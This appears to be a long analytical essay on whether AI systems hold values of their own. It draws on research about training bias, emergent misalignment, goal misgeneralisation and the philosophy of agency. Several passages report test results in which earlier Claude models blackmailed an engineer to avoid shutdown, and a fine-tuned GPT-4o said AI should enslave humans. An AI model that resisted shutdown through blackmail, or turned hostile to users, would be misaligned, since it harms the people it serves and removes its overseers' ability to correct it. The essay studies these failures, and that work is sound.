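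In another check, the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, and the trend mostly reversed too, so that training on more Democratic answers produced more Republican ones. Replacing the option numbers with letters weakened the trend, slightly after supervised fine-tuning alone and heavily on some other training paths. Much of what the models learned seems to have been which number to give. The experiment is good evidence that training can exaggerate an imbalance in the data, but weaker evidence that the models took up one group's outlook.

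### Removing a preference and passing it on

A company that finds a political lean in its model may try to remove it with further training. Liu and colleagues retrained eleven Llama models, whose preferences ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, on every data mixture. The table compares the results with the exaggeration each path produced when the earlier stages used balanced data.

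| Training after the first round of supervised fine-tuning | Average exaggeration of the mixture, in percentage points | Models, out of 11, that no mixture could bring to equal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None (for removal, a second round of fine-tuning) | 13.8 | 0 |
| DPO | 17.9 | At most 2 |
| GRPO | 11.4 | At most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 | 4 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 | 3 |

*Llama 3.1 8B on party questions that the training covered, from Liu and colleagues.*

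A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced corpus removed even strong preferences. With DPO, balanced data barely changed the models' preferences, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to shift. A developer who tried to correct a bias by using DPO on balanced data might therefore change very little. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the least, but it also preserved the most of the old preference.

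Models that give similar answers can differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues halved the adjustments made in the last of two training stages. In models that had given Democratic answers after both stages, 1 per cent of those answers switched to Republican ones, compared with 59 per cent in models that had given Republican answers after the first stage and Democratic answers after the second. Current answers alone are therefore a poor guide to whether a model holds a value consistently under pressure.

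Preferences can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated training material. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teachers with opposite preferences, had them answer 5,000 questions each from sets on arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense, and trained students on the answers. A reader would have found no political views in the arithmetic answers, but the students still differed on the opinion questions in the same direction as their teachers. The effect was small. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 percentage points on average, and the students' by between 1.5 and 5.6.

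This may help to explain why Google has had trouble removing unwanted traits from Gemini. Supervised fine-tuning sets so much of Gemini's behaviour that engineers could try to remove a trait by deleting the training examples that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It studies three traits that the fine-tuned Gemini models had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. It considers seven possible explanations for the filters' failure. Whichever is right, developers can unintentionally give a model a trait they meant to keep out.

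### Values that developers write down

The education researcher Stephen Downes, commenting on a column by Ruth Chang, argues that an AI system learns people's actual values, not the ones they profess, from the examples they give it. The results on WildChat and Alpaca fit his argument well. But some developers also write down the values they want and use the text in training, which is the closest they come to deliberately choosing a machine's values.

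OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, in May 2024 and has revised it since. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar document called a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a detailed statement of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and say that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. Several Claude models are listed among its contributors.

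People outside the company can write such a document. Huang and colleagues (2024) gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans on an online platform for public deliberation. A model trained on these principles showed less measured bias than one trained on the version researchers wrote.

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic warns that the model's outputs might not always match the document. The constitution's effect is hard to measure because most chatbots are polite and helpful anyway. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of one of Anthropic's evaluations, describes a test that helps separate this effect from general good behavior. A second model tests 40 areas where the constitution calls for something other than what a generally well-behaved model would do. It creates situations that force a choice between the two, and each conversation receives scores from −3 to +3.

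Experiments that add the document to the training are more informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a known fault in Anthropic's earlier models. In fictional scenarios, a model acting on a company's behalf would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before a model's post-training, the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, all generated by language models. After the usual chat training, this model blackmailed the engineer in 19 per cent of trials, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained without the extra text. The stories did not mention blackmail or resemble the test.

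Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant in a similar situation behaves well. Averaged over three tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma. Most of that improvement depended on having Claude revise each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent.

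These results count against a simple version of Downes's view, because telling a model what to value and why worked better than only showing it examples of good conduct. But the company tested its own models in scenarios it designed, so a low rate is direct evidence only about conduct in those scenarios. The researchers found that training on situations like those in the test could improve the test result without improving behaviour on a broader audit. They also name the risk that a model memorises the constitution without internalising it, in which case it would represent Anthropic's values accurately without holding them.

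### When a system learns a different goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the objective is exactly what its designers want. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play it and rewarded the program only for getting the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they placed it elsewhere, the program dodged every obstacle but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

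The reward had been correct in every training level. But reaching the end had always meant getting the coin, so a program that pursued the end earned the same reward as one that pursued the coin. In new levels, the programs still played skilfully but did not pursue the intended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from proxy failure, in which the measure itself rewards the wrong thing. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the mistake became much less common.

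Something similar happened to the models that learned which number to give in the opinion survey. During training, the same number had always gone with the same opinion, and only reversing the options separated the two. In both cases, people supplied everything the system learned from, including a coincidence they had not thought about.

### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of bad training data can affect a model's behavior well beyond the subject of that data. In a study first reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about one answer in five was hostile or dangerous. The model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or suggested something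 harmful to a user who was bored.

In a control version of the training data, the user said he needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but a model trained on these examples did not become hostile, so the code alone cannot explain the change. One natural interpretation is that the hostile model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over dangerous code, and then answered other questions as such an assistant might.

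Other researchers have since produced the effect, which they call emergent misalignment, with different data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

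*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence about the cause. A network represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in which researchers can look for patterns associated with a particular kind of character. In this experiment, narrow training made 27.7 per cent of the judged answers misaligned. When the researchers removed one set of patterns throughout the training, the rate was zero and the answers became more coherent. When they added the same patterns to a model that had received no bad training, it gave misaligned answers. Since the patterns existed before the narrow training, the model must have learned them earlier.

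Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They could predict how badly a model would answer a question after narrow training from the activations the question produced before that training. The damage was broad but uneven, and the model's state before training partly determined which answers were most affected.

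Other work gives reasons for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it brittle. The length of the answers in the training data accounted for much of why a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but its explanation as still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes considerably when a different model judges the same answers, and that the usual score does not distinguish a misaligned model from one that has become less capable.

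The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, and comparing 20 per cent in one experiment with 40.7 per cent in another means almost nothing. The evidence is much stronger that narrow training can change the values a model expresses far outside the subject of the training. The people who prepare such data know what is in it, but they could not have predicted the result from the examples alone, because it depends on what the model had already learned from a vast amount of other text.

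### Whether human data lead to human concerns

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, they reject the hope that drawing so heavily on human writing will lead models to care about roughly what people care about.

They grant that human data make human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, since a model has to learn a good deal about the words "love" and "kindness" to predict text that contains them. But they do not think this means the model will steer towards love or kindness as people understand them. They say its aims depend on a complicated mix of internal processes that nobody designed, and cite chatbots that seem to try to keep psychotic users psychotic. They expect these processes to settle into a new balance as a system becomes far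 more capable and its circumstances change. Some drives loosely related to human concepts may survive, but they think a system is unlikely to care about people in exactly the right way, and that most outcomes that come close would still end badly.

The effect of human data has been compared to making the task easier for monkeys trying to type *Hamlet* at random. Asking for only the first act and correcting the spelling would improve their chances enormously, but the task would still be hopeless.

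The distinction between having a concept and caring about it is sound. The comparison with monkeys is weaker because it relies on what the argument is meant to prove. Monkeys type at random, so any improvement starts from almost nothing, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a model towards human text and then towards answers that people prefer. Experiments have to determine how close it gets.

The best reply draws on such experiments. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model meets a situation its safety training did not cover, it falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AI systems, much of which comes from science fiction. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. When the researchers added stories about well-behaved AI systems, the model behaved better in situations the stories did not describe. Here human concepts of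 good and bad conduct affected the model's behaviour as well as its vocabulary. Emergent misalignment suggests the same thing. A model trained to betray users in one respect became malicious in ways that people would recognise, although it could have changed in ways that made no sense to us.

A defender of this reply can also question how closely an AI system's values must match human values. Values that differ slightly, as Carlsmith's "schmonesty" differs from honesty, may be close enough in practice.

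Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, however, concerns systems much more capable than any in these experiments, in situations far from their training, where small differences between concepts may matter more. Tests on present models cannot settle that claim. The experiments do show that human data can influence what a model does as well as what it understands, although the best result from documents alone still left blackmail in 19 per cent of trials. It is unclear whether that influence would survive a large increase in ability, and the case for pessimism depends mainly on whether it would.

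### A more accurate first premise

The experiments support the weaker reading of the first premise, with a qualification:

1. What a current AI system pursues can be traced to objectives, data and training methods that people supplied, although people may not have chosen it, wanted it or known about it.

An AI system's values can be traced to their sources only loosely. In the experiments, researchers could see the effect of each factor by varying one at a time, but nobody can do this for every opinion of a commercial model that learned from a large part of the web. Models also write or revise much of the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, and Claude revised its own training examples. People started and approved these processes, but often without reading most of the output.

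Chance also plays a small part. Liu and colleagues repeated their training on the party questions with different random settings, which affect things like the order of the examples, and the agreement scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.08. The same people could therefore supply the same material twice and get slightly different results, though this variation does not give the machine a source of values of its own.

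The weaker premise is still enough to hold a developer responsible. A company that trains on a dataset without checking what stances it contains has supplied those stances, and can reasonably be asked about them. But the premise supports the argument that AI is only a tool less well. We usually identify a tool by the purpose someone made it for or uses it for. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun program to get coins, but it learned to run to the right-hand wall, a purpose nobody had given it.

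## Whether a tool can have values of its own

The CoinRun program complicates the argument's second premise, which is that a system whose ends all come from others is a tool, and a tool has no values. Whether the program was still a tool when it ran for the wall depends on what "tool" means.

### Being used as a tool and being a mere tool

A restaurant owner hires a cook to make the dishes on his menu. He uses her skill for his own ends and might replace her with a machine if it cooked as well for less. In that sense she is his tool, but the word describes only her role. She cares about good bread and would still care if he sold the restaurant. A whisk has the same role, but it is a mere tool because it has no goals of its own.

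Whether it is true that a tool holds no values depends on what "tool" means. If it means anything that fills the role of serving other people's ends, the claim is false, because employees fill that role and have values. If it means a kind of thing, the claim is true almost by definition, but the argument then depends on a second claim, that any system whose ends come from others is a mere tool.

Owning a robot doesn't show that it lacks values of its own, since the law once treated enslaved people as property and they had values. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and she contrasts robots with human servants, who have goals and interests that they deserve to pursue. Much of Bryson's case is about what people should build. A company that can blame a robot for an injury escapes responsibility, and a man who befriends his robot gives it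 time that he could have given to people. These are good reasons to build mere tools, but they don't show that engineers have succeeded in doing so.

A tool can also have a value built into it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that an artificial agent has a moral value embedded in it if it makes decisions that bring about a morally preferable state of the world. A program that gives hospital beds to the sickest patients first would qualify. The paper does not treat such agents as full ethical agents like humans. Its claim is about the outcomes the program is designed to produce, so it is compatible with the view that the program itself values nothing.

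*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) discusses the proposal to create artificial moral agents, which are meant to share our values as well as act in line with them. It warns that their values might differ from ours.

### Four arguments that current AI holds no values

People who think current AI systems are mere tools give several reasons, which are easy to confuse. Each reason combines a claim about what having values requires with a claim about the systems.

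| Argument | What valuing requires | What current AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed ends | Ends that are one's own | Any end that people did not supply |
| Nothing at stake | Being something for which events can go well or badly | Any such stake in events |
| No stable self | A holder that lasts | Anyone behind the roles it plays |
| No feeling | A disposition to feel joy, hurt or something similar | Feelings |

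Only the argument from borrowed ends relies on where a system's ends come from, so it is the one that the second premise needs.

### Borrowed ends

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about milk only when people use it that way. A shopper's thought of milk has intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's use of it. Searle holds that the symbols in a computer have only the derived kind. If he is right, a chatbot's sentence about honesty is like the word on the list, and the concern for honesty belongs to the people who wrote, chose and read such sentences.

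Bryson similarly argues that people determine a robot's goals, whether directly, by specifying its intelligence, or by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. Even when their influence is indirect, robots exist only because people decide to make them. She concludes that a robot cannot even mind being frustrated unless somebody programs it to find frustration distressing.

One reply is that human purposes are borrowed too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed his suggestion that people are survival machines for their genes. He points out that the biology is not controversial. Human bodies come from a design process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes. A mother's love for her baby exists because it helped her ancestors' genes to spread, yet nobody concludes that the love belongs to the genes. If ends were merely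 borrowed because they came from an outside source, people would have no ends of their own either.

Searle's defenders can answer that genes have interests only figuratively. Natural selection has no mind, so a mother can't be borrowing her purpose from anyone, whereas a robot's designers have minds and intend things. In slides for the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, a large AI conference, Bryson likewise says that people's authorship of robots differs fundamentally from their relationship to "humans or other evolved systems". This answer saves Searle's argument but changes it, because an outside origin no longer makes a purpose borrowed unless somebody intended the result.

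Trained systems often don't fit that description. The word "milk" on a shopping list can only mean what its users mean by it, but the CoinRun program's goal differed from the one its engineers intended. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the general point that simple artefacts take their meaning from their function in human practices, while an AI system's internal states may have "a sort of meaning" that its makers do not know and that does not serve them. A defender of Searle will deny that this is meaning in the full sense, but can no longer say that the program's goal belongs to the engineers, because they never had it.

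### Design, upbringing and manipulation

Some goals of AI systems do match what their developers intended, such as the honesty that a company writes into its training documents. For these goals, the argument holds only if deliberate design differs from upbringing in a way that matters. Parents also instil honesty on purpose, and a child doesn't choose her parents or the language and customs she grows up with.

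The philosopher Derk Pereboom, who works on free will, invented four cases that bear on this. In each, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons, acting on desires that he endorses. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his household and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not to blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to change the verdict. He concludes that Plum is not to blame in the fourth case either.

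Many philosophers reject that conclusion. But whoever is to blame in the case of early programming, it still seems natural to say that Plum values his own advantage. We might hold the neuroscientists responsible for the murder and also call Plum selfish. If that is right, an agent deliberately designed to have a value can still have that value without being responsible for it.

Alfred Mele describes a case where design seems to be a stronger reason to deny that someone's values are her own. Ann is a philosopher who has devoted herself to her work. Beth is as gifted but more easygoing, and their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He has brainwashers remove Beth's values while she sleeps and install copies of Ann's. The next morning the two women value the same things to the same degree, but Mele argues that only Ann's values are her own in the sense that autonomy requires. The brainwashing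 bypassed Beth's capacity to control her mental life, and she cannot now shed the new values.

This lets defenders of borrowed ends distinguish brainwashing from upbringing, but it fits language models badly. Beth was wronged because she already had values and could think about them. Before pretraining, a network has no such capacities to bypass. A closer parallel is another of Mele's cases, in which a goddess designs a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later. His upbringing and his thinking are otherwise like anyone's. Although the goddess planned what he would do, it is hard to say which of his values is not his own.

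Beth's case is more like later retraining, such as when a company trains a model that already expresses a stance to express the opposite one. The comparison holds only if the model had something like Beth's capacity for self-control, which a defender of the tool view would deny. So Mele's principle cannot show that the model lacked values to begin with.

Raising a child also differs from training a model in that parents give reasons, which the child gradually learns to question. A girl whose parents taught her to respect her elders may decide at sixteen that her uncle has not earned her respect. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) treats this sort of self-reflection, the ability to evaluate one's own aims from the outside and induce oneself to change, as a condition of being a person. He knew of no work that had tested AI systems for this ability, and thought it unclear whether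 any system at the time could plausibly have it.

Chatbots readily write criticisms of their own values when asked. But a conversation usually doesn't change the model's weights, so the criticism has no effect on how the model answers the next user. Anthropic has used Claude to revise training examples, which comes closer to self-revision, but the company decided to have them revised and set the standard for the revisions.

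The ability to revise its values would make them an AI system's own in a stronger sense, as when an adult has made her parents' faith her own. Holding values doesn't require this ability, because a nine-year-old who owns up to a broken window values honesty before she has ever questioned it. The ability to revise values also doesn't remove their outside source, since the girl who judges her uncle uses a standard of fairness that she also learned from somebody.

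### Nothing at stake

Another argument, from Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), traces values to autopoiesis, the process by which an organism continually produces and repairs its own parts. An organism that stops doing this dies, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Natural selection has given organisms internal stand-ins for that distinction, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it grows scarcer.

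A language model does not maintain itself in this way. It produces answers for other people, and data centre staff maintain its power supply. Heylighen notes that if the power failed, the model would do nothing to restore it. He therefore attributes "acquired preferences" to current AI, not inherent values. It can absorb and apply the values in human text, but they lack the persistence and force that a body gives to an organism's values.

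This is a plausible history of how valuing began, but it does not settle what valuing requires now. People value things that do nothing for their own survival. A dying man may care a great deal whether someone will look after the village church when he is gone. Heylighen can explain how evolution produced a creature capable of such concern, but he would need a further argument to show that nothing else could acquire it. He also defines values generally as systematic preferences, without mentioning survival, and grants that language models have values in that looser sense.

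The claim that nothing can go well or badly for an AI system is also disputed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that, on some leading theories, a life goes better when more of one's desires are satisfied. If an AI system had desires, things could go well for it even without a body to maintain. On these theories, Heylighen's argument has the order backwards, because a system's stake in events comes from its desires.

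Heylighen concludes that AI has no inner reason to seek survival or power, which would be reassuring for safety. But in test scenarios, Anthropic's earlier models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. He could say that they had merely absorbed this behaviour from human stories. That may be true, but the blackmail would harm the engineer either way.

### No stable self

Values have to belong to someone or something, and on one influential view, a chatbot contains nothing they could belong to. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) distinguishes the simulator from the characters it produces. The simulator consists of the pretrained model, the procedure that picks each next word, and the interface. It can continue a text in the voice of a helpful assistant or a jealous lover, but by this account it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. The paper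 argues that "it is role-play all the way down", so users who trick a chatbot into making threats are mistaken if they think they have exposed its true character.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the model as generating a set of characters in superposition rather than playing a single fixed role, which means that several characters are compatible with the conversation at any point. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother, she might get a gentle adviser the first time and a stern one if the answer is generated again, and neither would have been there all along. The paper regards a simple chatbot's professed desire to survive as mere role play, because the chatbot has no self worth preserving.

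Shanahan and his co-authors supply part of the best reply. They concede that when role play affects the world, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". If the system can send email, for instance, a message it sends in character still arrives. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* also allows that, in a narrow context, there is little difference between role play and authenticity.

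Post-training strengthens the reply because it makes some characters far more likely than others, and developers try to make one of them appear in every conversation. Human character also forms partly through roles. A new teacher may begin by imitating a colleague's patience, and after ten years nobody would call it an act. But the teacher existed before she took up the role and can leave it at the end of the day, while Shanahan's simulator has no such person behind the character. The role-play view therefore shows that an AI system's values, if it has any, belong to a trained and fairly stable character and are only as firm as that character.

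### No feeling

If valuing something requires at least a disposition to feel, a system without feelings values nothing. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. He asks what features a state needs to represent things that way, a question we cannot answer from a system's fluent talk about its moods.

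Heylighen thinks that language models feel nothing, and one reason he gives is that insults have no lasting effect on them. A model may answer a rude message with "that makes me feel anxious", but the next user meets the same model in the same condition, and if somebody deletes the chat, no trace remains. An insulted person still has tense muscles and raised stress hormones hours later. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish his conclusion, because an insult can hurt a man with severe amnesia even if he forgets it within a minute.

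Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini question whether desire requires feeling. Most theories of desire do not mention consciousness. The hedonic theory would rule out desires in systems without consciousness, because it defines desiring something as being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, but a person might act from duty without pleasure. The argument from feeling is the hardest of the four to answer, because there is no agreement on how to test for feeling in machines or on whether valuing requires it. It does not support the second premise, because it does not concern who chose a system's objective.

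### The case for agency

The opposite case begins with Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, he holds that any system whose behaviour this predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". To rule out silly cases, the stance has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed one does. A thermostat fails this test, because we can predict its behaviour just as well by knowing that it closes a switch at nineteen degrees as by saying that it wants the room to be warm.

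Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this and other theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. In one experiment, researchers put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into the plan. An observer who didn't know about the party would struggle to explain why the agent held so many conversations.

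By Dennett's test, the agent therefore has the desire. It also has the desire according to theories that define a desire as a tendency to act in ways that would bring something about, given one's beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that language agents can have beliefs and desires under almost every theory they consider. The hedonic theory is an exception if artificial systems cannot be conscious.

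The party is a better example of a desire than of a value. A researcher typed the goal into a file, and deleting that sentence would delete the desire. Values that training puts into the network are harder to remove, though they don't always last.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets a stricter test based on how a system learned. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, under which a bird's pecking at red pellets counts as an action if the bird learned to do it because something in its visual system responds to them. Butlin objects that this theory would also count AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, as an agent. AlexNet learned to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, but it is hard to name a goal it was pursuing. Its label for one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next.

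Reinforcement learning is different because the program's outputs change what it meets next, and it learns from a reward instead of from the right answer. In a common method, called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

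where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose that a program must open a door, which earns nothing, to reach a coin that earns 10 points and ends the game. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. When it first takes the coin, the error is 10, so its estimate for taking the coin rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The program has begun to open doors for the sake of coins.

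Butlin argues that this sensitivity to the consequences of its actions gives a system goals and makes it an agent. The system remains an agent after engineers stop training it, because its actions still result from that training. A second program that learned from labelled examples to copy its every move would not be an agent, even if observers could not tell the two apart. Pretrained language models are not agents by this standard either, because their guesses during training do not affect the text they see next.

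Butlin doesn't say explicitly whether language models meet his condition when developers train them further with rewards. A model seems to meet it if the training rewards it for finishing a task of many steps and its commands change what it reads at the next step. The case is less clear when the training rewards single answers, because an answer may count as one output, with nothing after it, or as a series of words in which each affects the next.

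Butlin thinks that the right kind of training history is what gives a system goals in the first place, whereas defenders of the tool view treat training as the reason a system has no goals of its own. But he is describing minimal agency, which a program that plays Atari games also has, and having it doesn't imply that the program values its score.

### The case against treating language model agents as normal agents

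Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, urge people to stop treating language model agents as normal agents. They argue that before we ask whether something plans or pursues goals, we must be able to identify it and recognise it later. An agent has to be distinguishable from its surroundings, persist within and across sessions, and avoid contradicting itself.

They name four features of language models that undermine these conditions. The model keeps no record of past exchanges unless someone puts them back into its input. It picks words partly at random, so the same request can bring different answers. Small changes in wording can greatly change its behaviour. Its only contact with the world is through text, which may leave things out. Adding a memory helps, but in their view the agent's apparent persistence then depends on how somebody selected and summarised its past.

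Perrier and Bennett argue from the simplest set-up, a bare model that answers single requests, and their case is strongest there. A Smallville agent's memory stream is as much a part of the agent as the language model is, so it is a little unfair to say that the agent forgets because the model does. Randomness alone also does not rule out a goal. A nurse words her advice differently each time without changing what she wants for her patients. Variation in what the system pursues would count against a goal, and Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring that variation before, during and after deployment.

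### A test of goal-directedness

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured some of it in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first released in February. They gave a fairly small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a square grid, and it had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ran from 7 to 15 squares a side and from open floor to full mazes, with ten random grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid. The researchers compared every step with the best possible ones.

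The model's steps were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7 per cent on the largest and 66.6 per cent in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. Because these changes altered the text of the map, the result is modest evidence against the concern that the model is sensitive to wording.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When they removed the door, so that the key opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. If they are right, the model had a tendency that competed with the user's goal and that neither the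 user nor the researchers had put there.

The model's poor steps might come from a poor grasp of the grid rather than a lack of purpose. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average but were vague about walls. Of the steps that were mistaken on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were correct on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four directions and often two of them lead towards the goal. Over all steps, the reconstructed map also accounted for slightly fewer of the model's choices than the real grid did, about 82 per cent against 87.

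The activations also held traces of a plan. Just before the model moved, the best decoder predicted its next step 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned about the problem, a decoder could predict five steps in a row 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. But when the researchers altered the activations, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they could not establish that the maps and plans they found were guiding its choices.

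These results support the moderate claim that a small language model can pursue a goal through obstacles and subgoals with something like an internal map. They provide no evidence on whether the model treated the goal as worth reaching, because the instructions set the goal and no test gave the model a reason to abandon it.

### The premise for a feed ranker and for a language model agent

A ranker like X's is a mere tool that learned from examples, much as AlexNet did. If an engineer halves the weight on replies, the order of posts changes and nothing in the system works to restore the old order. Anyone who knows the scoring formula can predict the feed without attributing a desire to the ranker. The premise leads to the right conclusion about this ranker, but for the wrong reason. The ranker lacks values because it has no ends at all, from any source.

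A different design could change that. Suppose engineers trained a ranker by rewarding it whenever a user returned over the following month, and it learned to show her certain posts now in order to get more visits later. On Butlin's account, it would be an agent with a goal. But it still probably wouldn't value her friendships or peace of mind, because they would influence its choices only to the extent that they affected her visits.

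The premise, as stated, is false for a language model agent. The agent is used as a tool, and people supplied everything it learned from, but neither fact makes it a mere tool. A narrower version of the premise does hold. An agent has no values if its apparent goals change with the wording of a request, the role it is playing or the contents of a file, because it treats nothing as worth protecting for long. Experiments can test whether a particular agent fits that description. Suppose a family asks an agent booking their hotel to take two years off their son's age to get a discount. If it refuses, and keeps refusing when they rephrase the request as a game, that is some evidence that it values honesty. Someone who thinks that valuing requires feeling would also need to know whether the agent feels anything, which no existing test can show.

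## Whether language models' preferences are coherent enough to be values

If an agent refuses to lie about a child's age, we would still want to see what it does in other situations, including some that nobody prepared it for, before calling it honest. Likewise, if a man hands in a lost wallet on Monday and keeps one on Tuesday, and nothing about the wallets explains the difference, we don't say that he valued honesty on Monday. A value connects a person's choices, so knowing the value often lets us predict the next choice.

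Economists call choices coherent when they fit together. At a minimum, this rules out cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) connect coherence with trust, arguing that we can't trust someone whose choice in one situation is no guide to what they would do in a related one, even if each choice was reasonable.

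Coherence alone doesn't make preferences values. A supermarket's price list ranks thousands of goods in a consistent order, but it doesn't value any of them. Experiments on language models could therefore support any of three conclusions. A model may express regular values, meaning it gives much the same answers when people repeat or reword the questions. Its values may be coherent, meaning its answers also fit together and extend sensibly to new cases. Or the model may hold the values, treating something as worth protecting for its own sake and as a reason to act.

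### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that language models' preferences are coherent. They wrote short descriptions of about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

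They then looked for numbers that would account for the choices. In the Thurstonian model they used, an outcome's utility varies from one moment to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², and the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability that x beats y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50 per cent, a gap of 1 into 84 per cent and a gap of 2 into 98 per cent. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, a cloud storage account has 0, and both variances are 0.5, a model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. A program adjusts all the averages and variances to fit the recorded choices, and the researchers test the result on choices that the program did not use.

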